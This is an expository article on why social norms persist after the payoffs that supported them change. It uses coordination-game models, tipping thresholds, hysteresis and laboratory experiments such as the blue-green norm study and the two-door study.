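# Why norms persist after the payoffs that supported them have changed

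## What does it mean for a norm to outlive its payoffs?

A social norm is a shared pattern of behaviour that depends on what people think others do and, often, on what they think others believe one should do. Norms regulate greetings, dress, contracts, retirement, marriage and revenge. Many norms help the people who follow them, and social scientists have often explained norms by these benefits, such as cutting costs or keeping order. That explanation does not easily account for norms that continue after the conditions that made them useful have gone. Researchers in economics, psychology, philosophy, anthropology and computer science have studied such norms.

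Smerdon, Offerman and Gneezy (2016), in *Everybody's Doing It*, give the handshake as an everyday example. On their account, it began around 2,000 years ago, when soldiers from opposing sides used it to show that they were not hiding a weapon. It took little effort and brought a large benefit, a peaceful conversation. Few people today need to know whether a new acquaintance is armed, and shaking hands can spread infections, but the custom has continued. Because of the infection risk, many American school administrators banned handshakes at graduation ceremonies during the H1N1 influenza epidemic of 2009, and the British Olympic team avoided them before events in 2012.

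Historians have not settled whether the handshake began as proof of carrying no weapon. Corfield (2024), in *Egalitarian greetings*, finds no single date at which people first shook hands. The oldest known image of a pledge made by hand, a bas-relief of the ninth century BCE, shows an Assyrian and a Babylonian king palm to palm, but both are armed, which is hard to reconcile with that origin. In Britain between 1700 and 1850, the handshake spread through merchants, who used it to confirm deals, and through Quakers, who shook hands on principle. It suited growing towns, where strangers often could not tell who outranked whom. *Shaking Hands and the Politics of Touch in Early Modern England* (2024) argues that it became a greeting earlier, but the evidence is thin because people seldom wrote about so ordinary a gesture. If the handshake spread as a greeting between equals, it may still serve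 that purpose. It is therefore more useful as an illustration of how a norm could outlive its use than as a documented case of one that has.

### A game with two actions

We can state the illustration exactly using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose two people meet and each either offers a hand (action A) or nods (action B). A payoff is what a person gains or loses from an action, given what the other does. If both choose A, each gets a payoff of *a*. If both choose B, each gets *b*. If they choose differently, each gets 0. This is a coordination game, in which each player does best by matching the other, so more than one stable outcome is possible.

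At first, matching on A is worth more than matching on B. After the norm has formed, the payoffs change so that matching on B is worth more. A change in the payoffs after a norm has formed is called a payoff shift. The specific numbers are arbitrary, since only their order matters to the argument.

| | Both choose A | Both choose B | They choose differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift (*a* = 3, *b* = 1) | 3 each | 1 each | 0 each |
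| After the shift (*a* = 1, *b* = 3) | 1 each | 3 each | 0 each |

An equilibrium is a state in which no one gains by changing their own action alone. Before the shift, two people get 3 each if they both choose A and 1 each if they both choose B. Both states are equilibria, because anyone who switches alone gets 0. After the shift, two people at A get 1 each and would get 3 each if they moved to B together. Anyone who switches alone still gets 0, so both states remain equilibria even though B is now the better one.

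More generally, A is an equilibrium whenever *a* is greater than 0, whatever *b* is. Raising *b* from 3 to 300 increases the missed gain but doesn't help the person who switches first. A change in payoffs alone ends the equilibrium at A only if *a* falls below 0, because failing to match is then better than matching on A. In a larger group, whether switching is worthwhile also depends on how many others have already switched, as in models of tipping.

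Gelfand, Gavrilets and Nunn (2024), in *Norm Dynamics*, describe norms as rising and declining, usually in small steps, according to their net benefit relative to competing norms. They use the term "cultural evolutionary mismatch" for a norm that no longer suits its environment. In the coordination game, however, a norm that nobody follows provides no benefit, so the group can keep matching on A even when a better alternative exists. The game fits more closely with Young (2015), who writes in *The Evolution of Social Norms* that norms respond slowly to changes in their costs and benefits and tend to shift suddenly when they do shift.

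### Conventions and norms

The philosopher David Lewis based his 1969 account of convention on coordination games. In the simplest example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), two people want to meet for dinner and do not mind which of two restaurants they go to, as long as they choose the same one. For Lewis, a regularity in a population's behaviour is a convention if everyone conforms to it, everyone expects everyone else to conform, all have roughly the same preferences, and everyone prefers general conformity as long as all but one conform. There must also be an incompatible regularity that everyone would prefer to be generally followed if all but one followed it. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

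None of these conditions requires the convention to be the best one available. A group that keeps matching on A after the shift can still satisfy them all, because each member still prefers a payoff of 1 to a payoff of 0, and B is the alternative that the definition requires. For most purposes, a convention can be defined more loosely as a regular way of acting that each member prefers to follow as long as most others do.

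A norm often also involves a belief about what one *should* do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) sets out the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, which distinguishes empirical expectations (others will do this) from normative expectations (others think one ought to do this). In that account, people prefer to conform provided they hold both. Usage varies, and Young deliberately applies "social norm" to everything from fine points of etiquette to strong moral duties.

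Conventions tend to become norms, as Lewis argued. Once a practice is widespread, each person can see that others expect and want them to conform, and anyone who departs from it risks reproach. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert replied that this shows only a tendency, since rational people could in principle share a convention without regarding it as a norm.

Reproach can sustain a norm by lowering the payoff from departing from it, say by *c*. A member who departs from A alone then gets −*c* instead of 0, so A remains an equilibrium as long as *a*, the payoff from matching on A, is greater than −*c*. With *c* = 2, a group can keep matching on A at *a* = −1, even though every member would do better to abandon it if there were no reproach. Young counts duelling, blood feuds and foot binding among the norms that social pressure sustains.

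Expectations can also outlast behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Colin Turnbull's 1972 report on the Ik, hunter-gatherers who were starving at the time. By Turnbull's account, they hunted alone to avoid having to share their prey, and went out of their way to avoid receiving gifts. This suggests that they still felt bound by a norm of reciprocity, since they would otherwise have had no reason to avoid these exchanges. An observer who counted only acts of sharing might have concluded that the norm had disappeared.

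### Hysteresis and lock-in

Two groups can face identical payoffs and behave differently. Suppose an older group settled on A when *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, and a younger group formed after the payoffs shifted to *a* = 1 and *b* = 3 and settled on B. Both groups now face the new payoffs, but members of the older group get 1 from each meeting while members of the younger group get 3. Only the past accounts for the difference. This dependence of the present state on past conditions is called hysteresis.

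Hysteresis also means that undoing a change need not undo its effects. Suppose everyone shakes hands under the original payoffs, and then an epidemic pushes *a* down to −1 for a year while *b* stays at 1. A person now does better to nod even at someone who offers a hand, so the group moves to B. When the epidemic ends, *a* returns to 3 and shaking hands is again the better norm, but the group keeps nodding because a lone handshaker gets 0.

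*History, Expectations, and Leadership in the Evolution of Social Norms* (Acemoglu and Jackson, 2015) models the same dependence across generations. Each agent lives for two periods and plays a coordination game with agents of the previous and the next generation. In extreme cases, history completely determines whether the society has a norm of high or low cooperation. In intermediate cases, an occasional prominent agent, whose action all later agents can see, may counter the influence of history.

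Lock-in is a narrower idea. A group is locked in when a better state is available but the group cannot reach it through individual steps. A group that matches on A at *a* = 3 and *b* = 1 is stable but not locked in, because no better state is available. After the shift, the group behaves the same way but is locked in, because a better state is now available.

### Which norms are obsolete?

An obsolete norm once served the group, but its members would now gain by jointly replacing it. Smerdon and his co-authors use a wider category, the "bad norm", where a plurality would prefer the group to shift to a behaviour that is better for the group, and largely for the individuals in it, but coordination problems prevent the switch. They conjecture that bad norms begin as good ones and turn bad when conditions change, though this need not be the history of every bad norm.

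Some norms were bad from the start. In the minimum-effort game, each player chooses how much costly effort to make, and the lowest choice determines the whole team's productivity. Smerdon and colleagues note that players in laboratory experiments usually settle quickly on a safe outcome with low payoffs, unless the group is very small. They do this without any change in the payoffs. The equivalent in the two-action game is a group that settled on A when *b* was already 3. Nobody could distinguish that group from one with an obsolete norm by looking only at present payoffs.

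Other norms persist because some members still benefit from them. Suppose that matching on A gives half the group a payoff of 3 and the other half a payoff of 1, and that matching on B gives the reverse. The first half would lose by moving from A to B, so it has a reason to resist. Norms that support inequality between social classes, which Young lists among the long-lived ones, may often work this way. They may be unjust, but they are obsolete in the sense defined above only if the people they favor would also gain from a change, perhaps because the others could compensate them.

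Dislike is even weaker evidence that a norm has outlived its payoffs, because people can resent a rule that still serves them. For example, two people who are cut off during a telephone call would each rather the other rang back and paid. A convention that the original caller rings back will annoy original callers, but without any convention, both people may ring at once and get a busy signal, or both may wait. People can also be fond of a rule that no longer serves them.

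Whether a norm can outlive its payoffs depends on what "payoff" means. Game theorists often include non-material things such as approval, or pleasure in doing what one's parents did. If the word covers everything that moves people to act, no norm can outlive its payoffs, since anyone who follows a norm must be getting something from it. It is more useful to say that a norm has outlived its payoffs when the group as a whole no longer gains from following it rather than an alternative. People may then follow it only because they benefit from doing as others do, or because of something that is not a benefit at all, such as a mistake.

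### Four causes of persistence

A norm may persist because it is still an equilibrium. Members know what has changed, but they keep following the norm because anyone who abandoned it alone would be worse off. If this is the explanation, well-informed people would keep to the norm but switch readily once they were sure that the others would switch with them.

Members may instead misjudge what the others want. In pluralistic ignorance, most members privately reject a norm but wrongly believe that most others support it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1972 study by the psychologist Robyn Dawes in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, yet they estimated that only half of other landlords would. People help sustain these errors when they hide their own views to fit in or escape criticism, which is called preference falsification. If pluralistic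 ignorance were the cause, what members say anonymously about their own views would differ from what they guess about everyone else's.

Some people have a tradition bias, a preference for doing what has always been done, apart from any material or social reward. This differs from the group attachment that Smerdon and his co-authors model, in which a person gains from each other member who makes the same choice. Someone with a tradition bias would carry on after the others had stopped. Children show a related tendency when they copy adults' unnecessary actions. According to studies that Gelfand and colleagues review, children believe these actions ought to be performed even after learning that they don't help achieve the goal. Tradition bias would be evident if people followed a norm when nobody was watching, they knew it left them worse off, and nobody else's choice affected the result.

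Finally, learners may never find out that the payoffs have changed. In Young's models, people know only their own past experience and a sample of other people's. If everyone in a group chooses A, that sample doesn't show the payoff from matching on B, and a person who tries B alone gets 0 and may conclude that B is worthless. The philosopher Tyler Burge imagined an extreme case, an isolated society whose members believe on religious grounds that theirs is the only possible language. If a norm persisted because people didn't know the payoffs had changed, they would give wrong answers when asked about the current payoffs of the two actions, and would change their behaviour once they saw the true figures.

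It can be hard to tell which explanation fits a real case. The American social security system originally encouraged people to retire at 65. In the early 1960s a change in the law made the expected benefits essentially the same for anyone who retired between 62 and 65, yet a spike in retirements at 65 lasted until well into the 1990s. Lock-in explains this poorly, because people could retire at 63 whether or not others did. Young thinks that people had come to see 65 as the normal age and kept using it as a rule of thumb, though some may also have wanted to retire when their friends did. The spike is equally consistent with many workers not having understood the new rules. Telling these explanations apart takes tests designed for the purpose.

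The causes can also work together, but the same information does not affect them all. Smerdon, Offerman and Gneezy (2019) treat two of them as rival explanations in *Everybody's doing it*, the later, published version of their study. If a bad norm lasts because it is an equilibrium, it can thrive even when everyone knows what the others prefer, whereas a norm that lasts through pluralistic ignorance depends on uncertainty about those preferences.

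## Why does nobody leave a norm that everyone would be better off without?

A group may keep shaking hands even when every member knows that nodding has become the better greeting, because a person who switches gains only if enough of the people they meet have switched too. How many is enough depends on the payoffs and is easy to calculate in the two-action game.

### How many others have to switch first

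In the handshake game, matching on A pays *a*, matching on B pays *b* and a mismatch pays nothing. Suppose that people meet at random and that a share *x* of the group plays B. Someone who plays A meets another A player with probability 1 − *x*, and so expects *a*(1 − *x*). Someone who plays B expects *bx*. B pays more when *bx* is greater than *a*(1 − *x*), which rearranges to

*x* > *a*/(*a* + *b*).

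This is the tipping threshold, the share of a group that must have switched before the rest gain by switching. The payoff shift, from *a* = 3 and *b* = 1 to *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, lowers it from 3/4 to 1/4. In a group of 21, where each person has 20 possible partners, a person used to gain by switching only if more than 15 of the others had already switched. Now a person gains if more than 5 have.

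The shift makes the old norm easier to dislodge, but the norm stays in place because a lone switcher still gets nothing. Raising *b* to 300 lowers the threshold to 1/301, or about 0.3%. In the group of 21, one person playing B would then be enough to make everyone else want to follow. Someone's decision to go first therefore depends on how soon they expect the others to switch, which a comparison of payoffs within one meeting does not include.

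People rarely know the true *x*, so they also have to act on the *x* they expect. In a group where everyone plays A, everyone expects A, and each day's meetings confirm this. If they all came to expect more than a quarter of the group to play B tomorrow, they would all play B then, even without any further change in the payoffs.

### Who goes first

*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) uses a threshold model, in which each person abandons a norm once a certain share of the others has done so, and takes into account people's hope of bringing others along. People choose between blue, the old norm, and green, which they have come to prefer. Anyone who prefers green gets an extra benefit *b* from choosing it, whatever the others do (*b* here is not the payoff from matching on B). When two people who chose different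 colours meet, each pays a penalty. A person's penalty grows with the number of people choosing the other colour, up to a maximum of *p*, so the first person to leave blue pays the most.

Their tipping threshold follows if the penalty is *p* times the share of the group choosing the other colour. Suppose that a share *q* has moved to green. Someone who chooses green meets a blue chooser with probability 1 − *q* and then pays *p*(1 − *q*), an expected loss of *p*(1 − *q*)². Someone who chooses blue has an expected loss of *pq*². The difference between the two is *p*(1 − 2*q*), so green pays once *b* exceeds this amount, which happens when

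*q* > 0.5 − 0.5*b*/*p*.

The threshold is always below one half when green is the better colour. It reaches zero when *b* equals *p*, and from then on even a lone switcher gains. This never happens in the handshake game, because nodding is worth nothing there unless the partner also nods. Many real norms are more like the colour game. For example, a smoker who quits is healthier even if all their friends go on smoking.

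Some people move before the threshold. Andreoni and colleagues write γ for the number of rounds by which a person thinks their own deviation will speed up the change. This belief multiplies the benefit of deviating by 1 + γ, so that the person's own threshold is

0.5 − 0.5(1 + γ)*b*/*p*.

If *b*/*p* is 0.2, someone who expects to have no influence (γ = 0) waits until 40% of the group has moved. Someone with γ = 1 moves at 30%, and someone with γ = 4 is willing to go first.

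A small difference in the tipping threshold can then determine whether a group abandons the norm. Suppose everyone prefers green and γ varies across people along a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, one of the cases that Andreoni and colleagues examine. If *b*/*p* is 0.3, the tipping threshold is 35%, and about 9% of people have a γ high enough to go first. Their move meets other people's thresholds, and the share rises to 23%, then to 59%, then to nearly everyone. If *b*/*p* is 0.2, the tipping threshold is 40%, and only about one person in 740 would go first. A group of 20 will almost always lack such a person and stay at blue.

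Andreoni and colleagues therefore predicted that groups would abandon the norm when the tipping threshold was below 35%, and that above 35% the chance of change would quickly fall to zero. They call the stuck state a "conformity trap", and they then tested the prediction in the laboratory. The 35% figure depends on the assumed spread of γ, and other plausible spreads give a cut-off between about 30% and 40%.

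### A norm that collapses late and returns late

People also differ in how much they like the alternatives, and their tastes vary from day to day. Smerdon and colleagues allow for this by building on a 2001 model by the economists William Brock and Steven Durlauf. Each person chooses +1 (the old norm) or −1 (the new option), and *m* is the average choice, so *m* = 1 means that everyone follows the old norm. The new option's average advantage, apart from what other people choose, is *d*, and the strength of the wish to match the group is *J*. Choosing the old norm adds *Jm* to a person's payoff and choosing the new option subtracts it, so switching to the new option lowers the social part of the payoff by 2*Jm*.

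On top of *d*, each person has a random private taste for or against the new option, and they switch if *d* plus this taste exceeds 2*Jm*. Let *F*(*y*) be the share of people whose private taste is below *y*. Then a share *F*(2*Jm* − *d*) stays with the old norm and the rest leave it. Subtracting the leavers from the stayers gives the average choice:

*m* = 2*F*(2*Jm* − *d*) − 1.

The average choice, *m*, appears on both sides of the equation because it depends on what people expect it to be. An equilibrium is a value of *m* that results from people's choices when they expect that value. Smerdon and colleagues find either one or three equilibria, depending on *d* and *J*.

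In this example, private tastes follow a logistic distribution of scale 1, which looks much like a bell curve. The condition becomes *m* = tanh(*Jm* − *d*/2), where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The table uses *J* = 2 and gives the share of the group that follows the old norm in equilibrium, first for a group that started with the old norm and then for one that started with the new option.

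| Advantage of the new option (*d*) | Coming from the old norm | Coming from the new option |
|---|---|---|
| −1.1 | 99% | 99% |
| −1 | 99% | 10% |
| 0 | 98% | 2% |
| 1 | 90% | 1% |
| 1.1 | 1% | 1% |

The middle column, read from the top down, shows what happens as *d* rises slowly. At *d* = 0 the two options are equally good, and 98% follow the old norm. At *d* = 1, 90% still follow it, although 73% would choose the new option if only their own tastes counted. The old norm survives until *d* reaches about 1.07, when the share following it falls from 85% to less than 1%.

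If *d* then falls again, the old norm does not come back at *d* = 1, and at *d* = 0 only 2% follow it. The group returns to it only when *d* reaches about −1.07, where the old norm is better by as much as the new option had to be for the group to switch. On a graph with *d* on the horizontal axis and the share following the old norm on the vertical axis, the path away from the norm runs along the top and drops at the right, and the path back runs along the bottom and rises at the left. The two paths form a closed loop, called a hysteresis loop.

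The figure of 1.07 is the value of *d* at which the curve tanh(2*m* − *d*/2) just touches the line *m*. Where they touch, the slope of the curve, 2(1 − *m*²), equals 1, so *m* is 1/√2, or about 0.707. Substituting this into tanh(2*m* − *d*/2) = *m* gives *d* = 2(1.414 − 0.881), or about 1.07. By symmetry, the threshold for the return shift is about −1.07.

Inside the loop there is a third, unstable equilibrium, which acts as the tipping threshold. At *d* = 0, half the group would have to try the new option at once for the rest to follow. At *d* = 0.5 it takes 37%, and at *d* = 1 it takes 21%. A norm can therefore have about as many followers as before even as the share of people needed to overturn it falls.

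The loop exists in this case only if *J* is greater than 1. With *J* = 3, for example, the old norm holds until *d* reaches about 2.61. When *J* is below 1, people's wish to conform is too weak relative to the variation in their tastes, so the share of followers falls smoothly as *d* rises and recovers along the same path as *d* falls. A norm that responds gradually to its payoffs therefore probably lacks the pull towards conformity that hysteresis requires.

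So far we have assumed that everyone knows *d*. Smerdon and colleagues also consider people who know only their own preferences and what the group did last time. Someone who has come to like the new option may infer that others probably have too. If people give weight *w* to the group's last choice and 1 − *w* to their own preferences, the effective pull of conformity shrinks from *J* to *Jw*/(2 − *w*). With equal weights, it falls to a third of *J*.

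In one example, with *d* = 2 and bell-curve tastes, a bad norm can survive at *J* = 8 if *w* is 0.5 but not if *w* is 0.4. If *w* is 0.75, *J* = 4 is enough. Smerdon and colleagues simulated 100 people with *J* = 8 and *w* = 0.5, with a random share starting on the new option. The bad norm lasted in about 20% of runs, and in all of those, less than a quarter of the group had started with the new option. They acknowledge that they picked *w* = 0.5 arbitrarily. Because the outcome is so sensitive to *w*, the model can show that a bad norm may persist, but it cannot predict whether a particular one will until somebody has measured how people form their expectations.

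### When only one person knows

Someone who knows that the payoffs have changed may also keep it to themselves. In *On the Persistence of Inefficient Norms*, Goyal and Janssen (1992) study two players who repeat a coordination game forever and cannot talk to each other. At first, each player earns 1 if both choose the left-hand action and less if both choose the right-hand one. The payoffs may change at a random moment, and only one player sees the change. Suppose matching on the right now pays α > 1.

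The informed player can signal the change only by playing right. The other player still plays left and gets 0 in that round. That player then concludes that the switch had a good reason and follows from the next round on. Let δ be the present value of a payoff of 1 that arrives one round later. Staying with the old norm is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ). Switching gives 0 now and α in every later round, which is worth αδ/(1 − δ). The informed player therefore switches only if α is greater than 1/δ.

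If the discount factor δ is 0.9, the players never take advantage of an improvement of up to 11%, even though a single bad round would secure it. If δ is 0.5, the payoff has to double before the informed player signals the change. The required increase is larger when there are more actions, because the uninformed player can tell that something has changed but not which action has improved, and has to search. With eleven actions, δ = 0.9 and a random search, the payoff would have to rise by about 71%.

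Two players are enough to keep an obsolete norm going in this game, even without sanctions or a conflict of interest. The result depends on the players not communicating. Goyal and Janssen note that the old norm would give way if both players knew about the change, and two friends could simply tell each other. In a large group it is harder to tell everyone and be believed, so the argument is probably stronger there, although the model has only two players.

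### Institutions and shared history

Sometimes people have to match an institution. In *The Persistence of Inferior Cultural-Institutional Conventions*, Belloc and Bowles (2013) contrast two carmakers in a deliberately simplified example. At Volkswagen, managers share decisions with a works council, and workers have norms of cooperating with management. At Fiat, managers give orders from the top, and workers have an oppositional culture. Volkswagen's combination is more productive, and both sides gain from it. But if Fiat's owners introduced joint management while the workers remained hostile, the owners would do worse than before, and workers who became cooperative under top-down management would not gain either.

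The switching condition has the same form as in the handshake game, except that each side's best choice depends on how many on the other side have switched. If the old norm paired with the old contract pays 1, the new norm with the new contract pays 3, and a mismatch pays 0, workers gain from adopting the new norm once more than a quarter of employers offer the new contract. Employers gain from offering it once more than a quarter of workers have adopted the new norm. Until enough employers switch, keeping the old norm is the workers' best choice, though it might look obsolete to an observer who ignored the contracts on offer.

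In Belloc and Bowles's account, an inferior arrangement lasts because nobody is organised enough to change it. They see this as complementary to explanations based on power, in which an elite blocks a change that could benefit everyone because it fears losing out in a later one. They are more sceptical of the idea that norms last merely because parents teach them to their children. By their calculation, this process alone would erase the cultural differences between populations within a few generations at plausible rates of transmission.

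Shared history can sustain a norm by affecting how people interpret what they see. In *History, Expectations, and Leadership in the Evolution of Social Norms*, Acemoglu and Jackson assume that people get only an unreliable signal of what the previous generation did. Two people who cooperate gain β each, and someone who cooperates alone loses α. Cooperating is worthwhile if the chance that one's partners cooperate, averaged over the older and the younger generation, is at least α/(α + β). People estimate that chance by combining the signal with what they already believe about their society.

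Suppose a signal is four times as likely to come from a cooperator as from a non-cooperator. In a society where 95% of people normally cooperate, Bayes' rule (the formula for updating a probability on new evidence) gives a 99% chance that the sender is a cooperator. Where only 5% normally cooperate, the chance is 17%. People in a distrustful society therefore see a friendly act as an accident and respond with distrust, so the norm survives evidence that might have undermined it.

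In this model, people's beliefs about their society depend on what the last prominent person did, since all later generations can see it. In one case, people care only about the previous generation, 5% of people always cooperate, 5% never do, and no signal is stronger than four to one in either direction. Everyone else then copies the last prominent person whenever α/(α + β) is between about 0.17 and 0.83, and the norm lasts until another prominent person acts differently.

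Unlike the lone switcher in the handshake game, a prominent person switches in full view of everyone. Everyone also knows that everyone else has seen the switch, so the next generation has reason to follow. Acemoglu and Jackson show that a prominent person who cares about the next generation's response will sometimes cooperate in a society where ordinary people do not. They have in mind acts like Nelson Mandela's in 1995, when he presented the Rugby World Cup trophy to South Africa's team while wearing the team's jersey, long a symbol of apartheid. For some payoffs, each generation after the prominent act is less sure than the last that its elders cooperated, and cooperation declines.

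The payoffs in this model never change, so a norm of low cooperation is inferior from the start. The model is indirectly relevant to obsolete norms because it explains why people might keep expecting the old behaviour after seeing a few exceptions.

### Do mistakes eventually dislodge a bad norm?

All of these arguments assume that people nearly always do what is best for them given what they expect, but real people also make mistakes and try things out. *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) models a large population whose randomly chosen members repeatedly play a game, each choosing the best reply to a sample of what others did in the past. In coordination games, play settles on a convention. If people also make occasional mistakes, enough mistakes will eventually coincide to move the society to another convention.

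Some conventions are harder to leave by accident than others. As mistakes become very rare, the society spends almost all its time in the conventions that *The Evolution of Conventions* calls stochastically stable. In a game with two players and two actions, this is essentially the convention that takes more simultaneous mistakes to leave. After the payoff shift in the handshake game, a quarter of the group can tip it from A to B by mistake, but it takes three quarters to tip it back. In the long run, then, the group will be at B, so on this view an obsolete norm of this kind is temporary. Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob published a similar theory in the same year as *The Evolution of Conventions*.

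But the hardest convention to leave is not necessarily the best one. With Acemoglu and Jackson's payoffs, a person gains 3 by cooperating with others who cooperate and loses 6 by cooperating alone. Two thirds of the group would have to cooperate by mistake to end a norm of not cooperating, while one third could end cooperation by failing to cooperate. Mistakes would therefore tend to lead this group to the worse norm and keep it there.

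Even where mistakes favour the better norm, the wait can be very long. Belloc and Bowles give a formula for it in their two-class model. With the payoffs of 1 and 3 from above, a quarter of one class has to deviate in the same period. If each person deviates 5% of the time, the expected waits are roughly as follows.

| Members in each class | Deviants needed in one class | Expected wait (periods) |
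|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 220 |
| 40 | 10 | 28,000 |
| 100 | 25 | 32 billion |

If people reconsider their behaviour once a day, the smallest classes take about seven months to leave an inferior convention, and the largest take nearly 90 million years. More rational people make fewer mistakes, so they take even longer. Belloc and Bowles conclude that an inferior convention among sufficiently rational people can last "virtually forever".

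Under the same formula, the wait depends heavily on the size of the improvement. If the new arrangement has a payoff of 9 instead of 3, deviation by a tenth of a class is enough to tip it, and the wait for two classes of 100 is about 30 periods instead of 32 billion. Random deviation is therefore a fair objection when the alternative is far better or the group is small, but a weak one when a large group would gain only moderately. Raising the payoffs of both arrangements can prolong the old one, because someone who deviates then has more to lose. Belloc and Bowles argue that free trade has this effect.

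These waits also assume that people deviate independently and that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. If people deal mainly with their neighbours, change is much quicker, because a new norm can take hold in one small cluster and spread from there. Change is also quicker if people deviate together. When the members of both classes of 100 act in blocks of five, each class behaves like one of 20, and the wait falls to about 220 periods. Belloc and Bowles point out that strikes and protests cluster in time and place, and that participants usually mean to change something.

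## What happens in experiments when payoffs change under an established norm?

In a laboratory, researchers set the payoffs, so they know exactly when a norm has stopped serving the group. They can also repeat the experiment many times to distinguish what usually happens from the effect of one stubborn member. In most experiments, a group settles on the option that pays best, and the researchers then change the payoffs to favour another option and see whether the group switches.

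### Blue and green

Andreoni and colleagues tested their threshold model on 1,020 students at the University of California, San Diego, whom they divided into 54 societies, nearly all with 20 members. In every period a computer paired people at random, and each person chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue. In each later period, each person had some chance of switching permanently to a preference for green, which then paid them more, and by the end everyone preferred green. The participants knew the penalties for choosing a different color from their partner and how fast preferences would change.

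Every society settled on blue. The researchers then varied how hard it was to abandon blue. In the baseline, the benefit of choosing one's preferred colour was only about 14% of the maximum penalty, so the tipping threshold was 43%. A larger benefit lowered the threshold to 30%, and a smaller penalty lowered it to 23%. In another condition, the members set the penalty themselves. The remaining five conditions kept the threshold at 43% and changed something else.

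| Condition | Tipping threshold | Societies that changed to green |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Members set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Opinion poll | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Smaller society | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for early movers | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Fast feedback | 43% | 1 of 6 |

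*Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, a VoxEU summary by the same three economists, reports that the share choosing green never rose above 20% in the baseline societies. In societies with a lower threshold, green gained ground over several periods, then took over quickly after passing the threshold.

The model correctly predicted the outcome in 23 of the 24 societies (96%) in the first four conditions, and the published 2021 article gives the same figure. The exception was the society that stayed with blue at a threshold of 23%. This is a good record, although the researchers estimated part of the model from the same data. On average, participants seemed to believe that their own move would speed up the change by 1.73 rounds, with a standard deviation of 1.91. When the researchers estimated the mean and standard deviation from half of the conditions, the model still predicted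 the others well. The experiment locates the cut-off less precisely, because the fixed thresholds were 23%, 30% and 43%, and a cut-off of 38% would fit the results for them as well as the predicted 35%.

Most people who moved early would have earned more if everyone had chosen blue throughout, even in societies that did change. These early movers tended to be more tolerant of risk and to dislike conformity more than the others. Men and women were about equally willing to move.

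### When members set the penalty

Outside the laboratory, the people who live under a norm also punish those who break it, so a society that wanted to change could make this easy by lowering the penalty. In the experiment, the participants who could set the penalty raised it over time, and five of their six societies stayed with blue.

According to VoxEU, people who still preferred blue initially set high penalties for deviating. Those who had come to prefer green then raised their penalties too, because they wanted to avoid the losses of a messy transition. By the time nearly everyone preferred green, the penalties were too high for anyone to start switching. People who had just lost a lot through a mismatch were especially likely to raise the penalty, although the next person to pay it was probably not the one who had caused their loss.

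Punishment can even sustain a practice that leaves everyone worse off. In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (2017), Klaus Abbink and three co-authors altered the public goods game, in which people decide how much to put into a common pot. A contribution normally costs the giver but benefits the group, whereas in their version it also made the group poorer. Groups whose members could punish each other contributed more than groups without punishment, and so earned less. In a second experiment, most participants judged it socially inappropriate not to contribute. These results correspond to the case in the two-action game where reproach keeps people choosing A after *a* has fallen below 0.

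The payoffs in Abbink's game stayed the same throughout, so no norm became obsolete during the experiment. Participants probably brought a rule from ordinary life, where contributing usually helps, and applied it in a game where contributing did harm.

### Changing expectations but not payoffs

The last five conditions in the colour game left the threshold at 43% and were designed to change what people expected of each other. The poll worked best. It let members state which colour they preferred in period 14, when a clear majority was likely to prefer green, and five of six societies then changed their norm. In the public information condition, the instructions described how preferences had developed in other societies in the experiment. Participants could have worked out most of this from the rules, yet four of six societies changed.

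The working paper reports that the norm changed in nine of the 12 societies with a poll or public information, while VoxEU reports ten. The abstract of the published article gives no count, but either number is consistent with its conclusion that interventions which create a common understanding of the benefits of change "help most societies abandon detrimental norms".

Paying people to go first was less effective. Andreoni and colleagues promised a reward to the four members who had chosen the eventually dominant colour for longest. Every society then had a group of early movers, but only three of the six crossed the threshold. The reward gave no incentive to the people who were slightly less willing to move, and a society also needs them to cross the threshold. They may also have become more reluctant because they would have been following someone who stood to gain more than they did.

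Faster information about what others were choosing seemed to discourage people from trying to change. Five of the six societies with fast feedback stayed with blue, and they made fewer attempts at change than the baseline societies. A person who tries green and immediately learns that almost everybody else is still choosing blue has little reason to try again. Three of the six smaller societies, with ten members each, switched to green, but slowly. Average earnings in the smaller societies were the lowest of all nine conditions because people spent so long choosing different colors from each other.

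With only six societies in each condition, much of this ranking could be due to chance, although the gap between the poll and the baseline is hard to explain that way. If a condition made no difference, a gap of three changes to none would still occur about 9% of the time, and a gap like the one between the poll (five) and the smaller societies (three) would be even more common.

The model also explains these five conditions less well than the first four. Its threshold was the same in all five, so the researchers attribute the differences to people's belief in their own influence. To fit the results, that belief has to be 345% higher with a poll than without one, and 39% higher with fast feedback. But these figures are derived from the number of societies that changed, so nobody could have used the model beforehand to predict that a poll would work and fast feedback would not.

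### Two doors

The students in the colour game knew that preferences were changing, but most of the 322 participants in an experiment that Smerdon and colleagues ran in Amsterdam had to guess. Groups of six or 11 chose between two doors, A and B, for 50 rounds. Each door's value to a person combined a common value, shared by the whole group, with a random personal amount that changed every round. People saw only the total. Door A started about 60 points ahead, but the common values drifted, and after round 25 door B was better. Someone who found B attractive in round 30 could not tell whether it had improved for everyone or only for them.

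People also earned points for matching. In a group of six with weak social payoffs, a person gained 8 points for every other member who chose the same door and lost 8 for every member who chose the other door. Strong social payoffs doubled these amounts, so someone who was the first to switch from a door the whole group had been choosing went from gaining 80 points to losing 80, a difference of about 32 euro cents in one round.

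None of the 15 groups with strong social payoffs had moved to B by the last round. Among the groups with weak social payoffs, five of the eight small groups and three of the seven large groups had. The small groups that moved did so in round 30 on average, compared with round 39 for the large ones. However, the difference in how many small and large groups had moved by the end was well within what chance could produce. Groups spent little time divided, because once about a third of the members had chosen B in the same round, the others usually followed soon.

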